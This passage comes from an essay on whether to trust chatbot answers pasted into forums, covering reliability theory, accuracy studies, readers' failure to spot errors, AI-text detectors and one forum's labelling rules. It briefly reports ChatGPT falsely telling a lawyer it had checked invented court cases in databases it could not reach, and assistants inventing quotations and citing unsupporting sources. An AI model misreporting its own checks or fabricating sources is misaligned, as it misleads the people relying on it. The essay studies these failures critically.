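"Right 95% of the time" could describe single claims or whole replies, and the difference is large. If a reply makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

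0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each claim in a ten-claim reply has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, about four replies in ten contain at least one error. For 95% of replies to be entirely correct, each claim would need to be right about 99.5% of the time. But real errors may not be independent. If a model misunderstands a question, it may get several claims wrong in one reply, and the same number of errors will then affect fewer replies. If the ten claims in a reply were always all right or all wrong, 95% of replies would be entirely correct. If no reply contained more than one error, only 50% would be entirely correct.

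Goldman also noticed that a series of processes can be very unreliable even if each one is fairly reliable, yet his theory counts the belief at the end as justified. He answered that the theory describes the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases. Chatbot answers make these cases common. If a web page describes rsync correctly 95% of the time, a model summarises the page correctly 95% of the time, and a poster copies out the relevant part correctly 95% of the time, all three steps go right only 86% of the time.

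An average can also combine easy questions with hard ones. Suppose that 80% of the questions people ask are common and a model gets 99% of them right, while the other 20% are rare and it gets 79% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%. The average loss from believing an answer without checking it then depends heavily on the kind of question:

| | Common question | Rare question | All questions |
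|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Average loss if an error wastes 1 hour | 0.6 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Average loss if an error wastes 10 hours | 6 minutes | 126 minutes | 30 minutes |

If a check takes 10 minutes, an asker who goes by the overall figure will skip worthwhile checks on rare questions when an error would waste an hour, and make needless checks on common questions when an error would waste ten. Over 100 questions where each error wastes ten hours, checking nothing loses 50 hours on average, while checking everything takes nearly 17. Checking only the 20 rare questions takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and errors on the common ones waste another 8 hours on average, for a total of a little over 11 hours.

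The saving depends on telling rare questions from common ones. A newcomer to rsync may think the question about the empty folder is basic. An asker who can't tell the difference should use the 5% figure and, with ten hours at stake, check every answer.

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. Someone who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside has used vision and, more narrowly, vision of a nearby tree in good light. Each description has its own success rate. Similarly, the tenth claim in the backup reply is an answer from ChatGPT, an answer about rsync, and an answer about what rsync does with an empty folder. Goldman admitted he had no precise rule for choosing among such descriptions. The narrowest possible description covers only this one answer, so its success rate is 0% or 100%, which doesn't help someone who doesn't yet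 know which. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest class of answers that the asker can recognise and for which somebody has a decent record of how often such answers are right.

The record may also be out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and it is unclear which period should count. Magnus thinks a single rate of true answers for chatbots makes no sense, because the rate depends on the system, the topic and the wording of the question, and because companies keep changing their systems. This is an equally good objection to "ChatGPT is 95% accurate" and "ChatGPT is unreliable", but it doesn't rule out a figure for a named model on a particular kind of question in a particular month.

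### Magnus's five methods

Askers seldom have such figures, so they have to judge a source in other ways. Magnus describes five methods people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them. The main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 as it behaved between its release and the end of 2023, so each argument may not fully apply to later systems.

Judging by authority means believing a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be such a source because it models only how people talk, not the world they talk about. An LLM trained on everything people have written about chess might play a decent game for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. However, researchers found that a model trained only on records of the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus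 replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else, including criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT responded that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

Many systems can now consult databases, open the rsync manual and link to it. If the asker follows the link and finds the passage, they are relying on the manual's authority, and the objection no longer matters. It still applies to answers without links and to links that nobody opens. Clark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that citations increased users' trust even when they were random. A reliabilist would say that the lack of a model of the world matters only if it makes the answers wrong. Magnus's argument implies that a chatbot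 will sometimes be wrong, but not how often.

Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but an LLM's fluency isn't evidence that it has. This objection to judging replies by their style applies equally to better models, because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones.

Magnus accepts that readers can use common sense to reject absurd claims. When he asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label found in only a handful of philosophy papers, it once stated that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis, because two of the names don't match. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, which anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo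 lived would reject. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of this kind, and common sense catches a smaller share of those that remain. It would not catch the false claim about the empty folder, which sounds reasonable.

Magnus objects more strongly to accepting claims because they are plausible. When a person says something plausible and means it, that is often reason enough to believe it, at least when little is at stake. But people signal when they are only guessing, and Magnus argues that a chatbot's expressions of confidence vary independently of what it is claiming. According to the research reviewed in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026), the confidence a model states in words can help predict whether it is right, but models are often overconfident, and the quality of their estimates varies with the model and the task. These findings weaken Magnus's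 argument without refuting it. An asker can learn a little by asking ChatGPT how sure it is, though a pasted reply seldom includes that information.

A reader can calibrate their trust in a source by testing it on what they already know. If it does well, they can trust it on the rest. Magnus points out that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. Chatbots are less predictable. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis without any earlier questions, it answered that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, ChatGPT could answer that question well and then describe the thesis wrongly at length.

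The backup reply has the same trap. An asker who knows rsync moderately well could confirm the first nine claims, conclude that the source was excellent, and believe the tenth. A model's knowledge may tend to run out in the same places as the reader's, because people and models both learn most about what others write about most. Stronger models know more but still have this problem. In the invented example of common and rare questions, a model would pass a test of ten common questions 90% of the time but a test of ten rare ones only about 9% of the time, so the first test would reveal little about its accuracy on rare questions. Goldman pointed out that conclusions drawn from varied samples are better justified than those drawn from a narrow one. Someone deciding how far to trust ChatGPT should therefore test it on hard questions whose answers they can look up.

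They also need to check separately whether the answers were right. In a puzzle for reliabilists, a driver called Roxanne believes her fuel gauge every time she reads it, without checking the tank. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and from this record she concludes that the gauge is accurate. A forum member who reports that ChatGPT has answered hundreds of their questions correctly may have done the same thing. Their report is much stronger evidence if they tested the answers, for example by running the code.

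Sampling means comparing several sources and believing what those sources agree on. Magnus thinks asking one chatbot several times, or several chatbots, is little better than asking once. He also wonders why someone who is going to consult traditional sources as well should consult a chatbot at all.

Confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. An asker who has never heard of `--backup-dir` could read the rsync manual for half an hour before finding it, but can look it up in a minute once ChatGPT has mentioned it.

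Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also more useful than Magnus allows. Vardi and Sedoc cite earlier work in which choosing a model's most frequent answer improved accuracy, and in which disagreement between its answers helped expose false claims. For recommendations between two options, they propose a series of tests. The first asks the question again, and the second rewords it or reverses the order of the options. Later tests add details to the situation or move to a related one. They would not rely at all on a recommendation that changes under either of the first two tests. In all seven models they studied, independent human judges tended to agree more with recommendations that passed more of the tests, and the relationship was statistically significant in six. The questions had no known right answer, so the result shows that the tests pick out advice people agree with, which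 may not always be correct.

An asker could gain from putting the same question to a model five times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 79% chance of answering a rare question correctly, and that all five answers match 90% of the time when the first is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If all five match, the chance that the answer is right rises to 89%. If they don't, the chance that the first answer was right falls to 39%. With an hour at stake, five matching answers make a 10-minute check unnecessary. With ten hours at stake, the check is still worthwhile, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

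### The comparison with Wikipedia

Magnus, who wrote about trusting Wikipedia in 2009, compares it with ChatGPT. In 2006 a writer in The New York Times asked whether readers could judge an encyclopedia entry credible without knowing its author. Most people now use Wikipedia without worrying about this, so a defender of ChatGPT might expect the present worries to fade too. Magnus agrees that, to some extent, people stopped worrying about Wikipedia without ever answering the question. But Wikipedia also improved, because its editors changed its explicit policies in ways that made it harder to add misinformation.

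Magnus couldn't see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. When people mock a terrible answer in public and the chatbot stops giving it, outsiders can't tell whether the company has improved the system or merely suppressed that answer. Search with links is a partial equivalent, since it lets a reader trace a claim to a page, as Wikipedia's footnotes do. But an editor who fixes a mistake in a Wikipedia article fixes it for all later readers, because they all see the same text. ChatGPT writes a new answer for each person, so the next person to ask may get the same mistake.

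A reply pasted into a forum is somewhere between the two. It stays in place, and other members can write underneath it. If the asker ran the scratch-folder test and posted underneath that the tenth claim had failed, later readers would know not to rely on that claim and could rely on the other nine much as they would on an encyclopedia.

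## How accurate the answers are and whether readers notice the errors

How much checking a pasted reply needs depends on how often such replies are wrong. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured this for programming questions in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They chose similar numbers of popular, average and little-viewed questions, from before and after ChatGPT's release, and entered each one in a new chat with its title, full text and tags. Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and with documentation and tutorials.

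The study found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. A single wrong statement made an answer count as incorrect, so the backup reply would have counted as incorrect despite its nine true claims. The most common fault, in 54% of cases, was that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Untrue or invented facts, including links to nonexistent pages, appeared in 36%, and faulty code in 28%. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer usually reports at once. Nearly half were logic errors, which may go unnoticed until the program does the wrong thing.

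ChatGPT's error rate varied with the kind of question, which a single average doesn't show. It made errors in 45% of its answers to the most viewed questions and 58% of its answers to the least viewed. The error rate was 47% for questions posted before its release and 58% for later ones.

The study supports the Stack Overflow moderators' statement in December 2022 that ChatGPT had a low rate of correct answers. But GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of replies people paste in today.

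### News answers in 2025

The largest test of the following years was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of AI answers about news by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o and Gemini's was 2.5 Flash.

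The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers. The biggest cause was sourcing, with 31% of answers having serious faults such as citing a page that did not support the claim or giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants.

Some of these errors were easy to spot. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors were very hard to spot without opening the sources. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that appear to be made up and altered a third. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

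The results again depended heavily on the question. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed opinions.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In its own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the questions and methods changed slightly and the first test used paid versions of some assistants. It still suggests that the answers were improving, though their accuracy was improving slowly.

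There are two reasons to treat the 45% with caution. The broadcasters have an interest in the subject because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists also found at least a minor problem in 81% of the answers, and much human writing might fail such a strict standard.

### More recent tests

By 2026 the accuracy of answers, at least about the news, depended heavily on the chatbot. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes tests on topics relevant to the US midterm elections, in which about 30% of answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. General claims that "AI answers" are usually right or usually wrong therefore obscure a more than fourfold difference in error rates between chatbots.

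For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks to see how the answers changed. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, and they gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The false claim about the empty folder likewise stretches something true too far.

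Full Fact got worse results when it chose questions about falsehoods already spreading online. In August 2026, it reported that several models had repeated false claims and misdescribed fake images, in some cases after it had published its own fact checks (Full Fact, 2026). So within a short period, Full Fact could report mostly good answers or a string of bad ones, depending on what it asked.

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly another. Someone who asks it directly can ask again, but a wrong answer pasted into a forum remains there for everyone who later finds the thread.

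### Answering and declining to answer

A system that declines the questions it can't answer is more useful than its score for correct answers suggests. The assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The 3,113 questions include some that individual broadcasters had added.

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a larger change when it questioned ten chatbots about false claims in the news. They repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, according to figures that the EBU quotes, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Because they had stopped declining to answer, the share of questions on which they avoided the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among only the questions they answered, the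 failure rate rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline figures imply. NewsGuard also chose subjects on which falsehoods were circulating, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions.

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Models must answer its 3,000 open questions without searching the web or using other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result, with 79% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

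People seldom paste "I don't know" into a forum, so readers there mostly see the questions that the model answered. When Fable 5.2 gave an answer, it was right about 87% of the time.

The same test has a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, and not among all its answers:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

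Fable 5.2's hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or more than half, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4%. A model that got 60% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 4% would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions, and about 97% of the answers it gave would be right. An asker might reasonably prefer it to a model that gets many more questions right but guesses more often.

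The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on what the asker stands to lose. The net score takes off one point per error. According to a formula from Kalai and colleagues, that penalty suits someone who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, while someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure should take off nine points. With the nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than the zero a model would get for declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair because Fable 5.2 was not told to answer only when it was at least 90% sure.

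These results support the argument for relying on sources that are usually right, because the best model answered well over half of the hard questions correctly without being able to look anything up. They don't show that it is right 95% of the time, and forum readers usually can't tell the model's confidence in an answer.

### What readers miss

An error does less harm if the reader notices it. Kabir and colleagues tested whether readers do with 12 programmers, most of them students. They gave the programmers questions from the study, each with two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person on Stack Overflow. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly two minutes an answer.

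The 12 participants failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers, even though they could usually guess which answer was ChatGPT's. Seven said ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but a sample this small could easily fail to show one.

The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was incorrect 77% of the time. The researchers had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, so most of the ChatGPT answers chosen at random would also have been incorrect. The 77% figure therefore does not necessarily mean that errors attracted the programmers.

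Two minutes isn't long enough to check a forum reply, though it is longer than most people spend on one. The researchers spent about 216 hours of work labelling the answers, or 25 minutes each. They recorded padding and omissions as well as errors, so a moderator could be quicker. Still, at that pace, reviewers with 20 hours a week between them could check only 48 answers a week. This is good evidence that bad machine-written answers take real work to find, which the argument from volume depends on.

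The 39% also allows a rough estimate of how well reading an answer protects an asker from errors. Suppose readers accept 90% of the correct answers, a figure the study doesn't give. At GPT-3.5's error rate, 480 of every 1,000 answers would be correct and 520 incorrect. Readers would accept 432 of the correct ones and about 205 of the incorrect ones. The share of correct answers would rise from 48% of all answers to 68% of those accepted, so about a third of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

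It is less clear whether machine errors are harder to notice than human ones, because Kabir and colleagues don't report how often the programmers overlooked mistakes in human answers. They did compare the wording of 2,000 pairs of answers, and found that people used more hesitant language and warned more often about a solution's side effects. ChatGPT's answers included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", which give readers fewer hints about where to look for errors.

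Some readers may also defer to the machine even when they have doubts. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, research by the Open Data Institute found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems either because they overlook signs of an error or because they trust the system's judgement over their own. Better models could make both habits worse, because people who have seen many good answers have less reason to look closely at the next one.

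### Links that nobody opens

Many chatbots now add links to their answers, which should make errors easier to find, but only if people follow them. In July 2026, Reeves reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links. The real share may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

In a 2025 experiment, Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raise users' trust. Clark and colleagues take this to mean that users rarely check whether a source matches the claim. That seems right, since anyone who opened a random link should have found that it was unrelated to the answer.

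*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news organisations the answers cited. This is a sensible way to judge an answer if the organisation really published the claim. In the EBU study, however, Gemini credited Radio France when it answered a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. The link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information, and the Radio France item Gemini quoted was satire, so trusting Radio France would have been a bad reason to trust the answer.

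An answer can be wrong even when the system has found a good source and linked to it correctly, because the system can misread the page or combine it with something else. In Forum AI's tests, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim.

If the poster in the backup case had kept a link to the rsync manual beside the tenth claim, many readers would have believed the claim more firmly, even though nothing in the manual supports it. A link should therefore count for very little until somebody has read the page it leads to. A short quotation from the manual is easier to check because readers can search for it.

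### Why no benchmark fits a pasted reply

These figures don't measure the error rate of machine-written replies on forums. That rate is hard to estimate partly because readers often don't know which system produced a reply. It could be the best model available or a free one from two years ago, and the poster may have given it only the question's title when the important detail was in the script.

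Forum questions may also be harder than test questions. Many people now ask a chatbot first and go to a forum when its answer fails. Members who know the subject can quickly answer an easy question themselves, so pasted replies may collect under the hard ones. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 70% of hard ones. On 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, it would score 90%. But if people paste its answers to 100 of the easy questions and 150 of the hard ones, only 200 of those 250 replies will be right, so the same model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

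Accuracy also depends on who pastes the reply. Somebody who knows rsync might notice that the tenth claim is wrong and delete it, while somebody who doesn't has more need of ChatGPT and is less likely to see the error. Careful posters can raise the accuracy of what gets posted. If those who pasted the 250 replies had tested them first and discarded half of the 50 wrong ones, 200 of the remaining 225 would be right, or 89%.

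A forum could estimate how often its machine-written replies are wrong by checking every claim in a random sample of those that members have labelled. It would learn little about unlabelled machine-written replies, whose posters may be less careful. It should also check a sample of human replies to similar questions, so that it can compare the two error rates.

### Compared with human replies

Most of the research doesn't compare machine answers with what people typically write. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, and ChatGPT's 3.21. But the researchers used accepted Stack Overflow answers as their standard, which had already satisfied the people who asked. An unknown member's first reply in a new thread hasn't passed that test. The EBU's journalists also rated the assistants' answers without rating news articles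 by people in the same way.

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute made a more useful comparison, between chatbots and the search engines people would otherwise have used. Participants researched political issues with one or the other, and the researchers measured their beliefs before and after. People came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive. The chatbots surely made some errors, but the pages a search finds also contain errors, and people have to choose among those pages themselves.

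The result is evidence against treating every chatbot answer as worse than nothing. It is weaker evidence about the backup script, because the asker needs a correct answer about an uncommon feature of one program, whereas many people have written about political issues, and knowledge could rise on average despite a few serious mistakes.

The argument from volume relies partly on the premise that machine-written answers are usually too poor to be worth having, and this premise has weakened the most since 2022. The premise that errors are slow to find has held up better, though the best evidence for it comes from 12 people and an old model. A forum that bans machine-written answers for inaccuracy is assuming they are worse than what its members would write instead, which is still uncertain.

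Someone who wants to trust a source that is usually right can at least use the newer error rates to decide what to check. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and would catch any error. If an answer has a 52% chance of containing an error, as GPT-3.5's did, it is worth checking when the error would waste more than about 19 minutes. That threshold rises to about 76 minutes for Fable 5.2, which was wrong about 13% of the time when it committed to an answer. An asker can therefore leave many more minor claims unchecked than in 2023, but the claim about the empty folder is still worth checking.

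## Whether machine-written replies can be identified, and what labels do

The sceptic who wrote "that's ChatGPT" was right but gave no evidence, and the poster could have denied it. A forum that wants to ban, label or discount machine-written replies must first identify them. It can ask posters, rely on members to recognise such replies, or use an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an LLM generated a text.

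*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such users identify AI text accurately. Admissions officers at an American master's programme did only moderately well when Isley, Gaebler and Goel asked them to guess which essays came from an AI, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). When the officers leaned towards AI, a commercial detector agreed 68% of the time.

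Members may also suspect people of using AI because they write well. In the thread *Prevalence of AI generated text in Tildes*, a newcomer to the discussion site Tildes wondered whether some members were using AI, because they could explain economics, then physics, then an obscure historical event within minutes. Regulars answered that many of them were older, had time to spare and looked things up before posting. One member, who wrote formally and had learned English from school and books, asked the others not to mistake that style for a machine's.

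### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is, by combining an LLM's probabilities for the words into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | earlier words))

If every word in a text had a one in four chance of appearing, the text's perplexity would be 4, and if the chance were one in twenty, it would be 20. LLMs tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people also write predictable sentences, especially when they have a small vocabulary or are following a set form.

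Other detectors are classifiers, which learn to distinguish human from AI text by training on large collections of both. Pangram, which the Effective Altruism Forum uses, is one of these. Its developers keep retraining it on the examples that are hardest for it to classify.

Both kinds produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A human text above the threshold is a false positive, and an AI text below it is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, while a detector provides no evidence for its result. A moderator therefore has no source to check the result against.

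### What recent tests found

Two independent tests give a fair picture of the leading commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), from the University of Chicago, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and blog posts, and a matching set written by each of four LLMs. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on text from newer models. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words and two kinds of AI passages. For one kind, the model got only a short prompt. For the other, it saw five pieces by a particular author and imitated them.

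| | Chicago: human text flagged | Chicago: AI text missed | Epoch: human text flagged | Epoch: plain AI text missed | Epoch: imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The Chicago figures are for a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four LLMs. Jabarian and Imas also report rates at thresholds they tuned on the same passages, which probably makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. GPTZero objected that the researchers had read the wrong field of its output, and reported that it came first in its own rerun.

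A forum member who pastes in a plain ChatGPT answer of several hundred words will therefore probably get caught if anyone runs a detector. Claims that detection is impossible are out of date. But although Epoch found no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, by the rule that zero cases in *n* trials is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. Epoch took five passages from each author, so its sample is somewhat less informative than 495 unrelated passages would be.

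Forum replies are also often much shorter than 500 words. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, including about 160 written by humans. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human-written restaurant reviews, and GPTZero 3.3%. Depending on the LLM, Pangram missed up to 7% of the AI-written restaurant reviews and GPTZero up to 20%. A one-line warning about unplugged drives gives a detector even less text to analyze.

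### Wrong accusations

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce many wrong accusations if people write most of the replies. Suppose a forum scans 100,000 replies, 1% of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 95% of machine-written replies and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 machine-written replies and 990 of the 99,000 human ones, so slightly more than half of the accusations are wrong.

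| Machine-written share | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 9% |
| 30% | 1% | 28,500 | 700 | 2% |

A successful ban makes a detector's accusations less reliable. If it cut the machine-written share of replies from 30% to 1%, the share of accusations that are wrong would rise from 2% to 51% with the same detector.

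The risk also adds up for people who post often. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 200 replies a year has an 87% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes someone's style for a machine's will repeatedly flag that person and not others. The errors then fall on fewer people, but those people look like repeat offenders.

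Requiring several detectors to agree would reduce false positives, but by less than if their errors were independent. In a 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of a set of human-written essays as machine-written. All seven flagged 19.8% of the essays, whereas with independent errors they would have all flagged at most 0.613⁷, or about 3%.

A forum older than ChatGPT can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own replies by scanning those from before November 2022. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero flagged virtually none of the applications from those years. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a forum would need about 3,000 old replies with no flags. The check matters because a detector can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, built a simple detector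 for Czech that wrongly flagged 1% of texts like those it was trained on, but 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

### Non-native writers

The 2023 study by Liang and colleagues is the source of the common belief that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. As Al Ali and colleagues summarise it, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had low perplexity. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged fewer of the students' essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native.

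Those detectors are now old, and later tests have mostly not found the same bias. Al Ali and colleagues found no such bias in three kinds of detector for Czech. Learners' grammar mistakes made their Czech less predictable, which outweighed the effect of their smaller vocabulary. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants, or among those who had to take an English test.

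The choice of detector matters far more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a human editor corrected them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. A forum that picks a free detector without testing it could falsely accuse nearly everyone, or accuse people because a colleague corrected their English.

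### Text that a person wrote and an AI edited

A detector can also correctly identify machine-written wording but mislead readers about where the claims came from, as it would with the reply that an LLM translated for the Portuguese-speaking administrator.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, but after the rewriting Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025 the figures were 80% and 49%, though some of their authors may already have used AI. The prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes. This goes well beyond correcting grammar, though the researchers call the edits light.

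Light AI editing can also cause detectors to flag human writing. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts that had received "extremely minor" edits from an older model, and GPTZero flagged 65%. Newer detectors often have a category for mixed text, but *MixDetect* (2026) notes that a single label or score for a whole text doesn't show how much AI contributed to each part. A score also can't show whether the poster checked the claims.

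### The Effective Altruism Forum's two policies

The Effective Altruism Forum first relied on authors to disclose AI-written text. From 7 May 2026, they had to do so at the top. Tremlett and Francis presented this as a compromise between banning such text and leaving everything to votes. The rule was less demanding than LessWrong's, which requires LLM output to go in labelled blocks. Readers would know what they were opening and could decide for themselves.

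Some members wanted disclosure for reasons unrelated to accuracy. NickLaing argued that votes can deal with bad research, but readers can't tell from votes whose words they are reading, and that people have a right to know whom they are interacting with. titotal thought disclosure would help honest authors too, since readers who notice unexplained LLM writing will assume it is spam, even if the author used an LLM only for translation.

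Objections came within days. Owen Cotton-Barratt said that a compulsory notice at the top implied that the post was "kind of bad", and that authors might choose ways of working that avoided the notice even if their posts got worse. Tremlett confirmed that the policy was partly meant to discourage AI drafting slightly, but expected that it would seldom make posts worse. Another member, Austin, complained that the warning box was scaring people into disclosing every use of an LLM, including copy-editing and feedback, which the policy didn't require. Tremlett had so far seen only one example of this.

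By July the moderators had seen many needless disclosures from careful authors who hadn't used AI or had used it only for research. Meanwhile, careless authors were vouching for low-effort generated posts by opening with a statement that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The notices had become a poor guide to the posts they appeared on.

The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide whether a post needed a disclosure, and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they dropped the disclosure requirement and began scanning every post. A post is now labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or gets no label. They chose broad bands over exact scores so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram being completely accurate, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label.

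Authors can see the likely label by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. The forum doesn't label comments or short posts called quick takes, though it encourages people to disclose AI use there. Leaving these unlabeled seems wise given how detectors perform on short text, but it means a pasted reply like the one about rsync would carry no label.

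This system handles errors better than automatic deletion would, because a wrongly labelled post stays up while its author disputes the label. Its main weakness is the preview, which also lets someone reword a generated post until the label disappears. The newsletter platform Substack added Pangram scores the same month but lets writers switch them off, as *This is the Line* promptly did. Readers there can't tell whether a writer without a score is hiding machine-written text or just objects to detectors.

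### What a label does to readers' judgement

A label can change a reader's trust for good reasons or bad ones. Suppose that on a forum 90% of unlabelled replies are right and 80% of labelled ones are. A reader who can't check a reply should trust a labelled one 10 percentage points less. If readers trust it 40 points less, the difference in accuracy doesn't justify the other 30.

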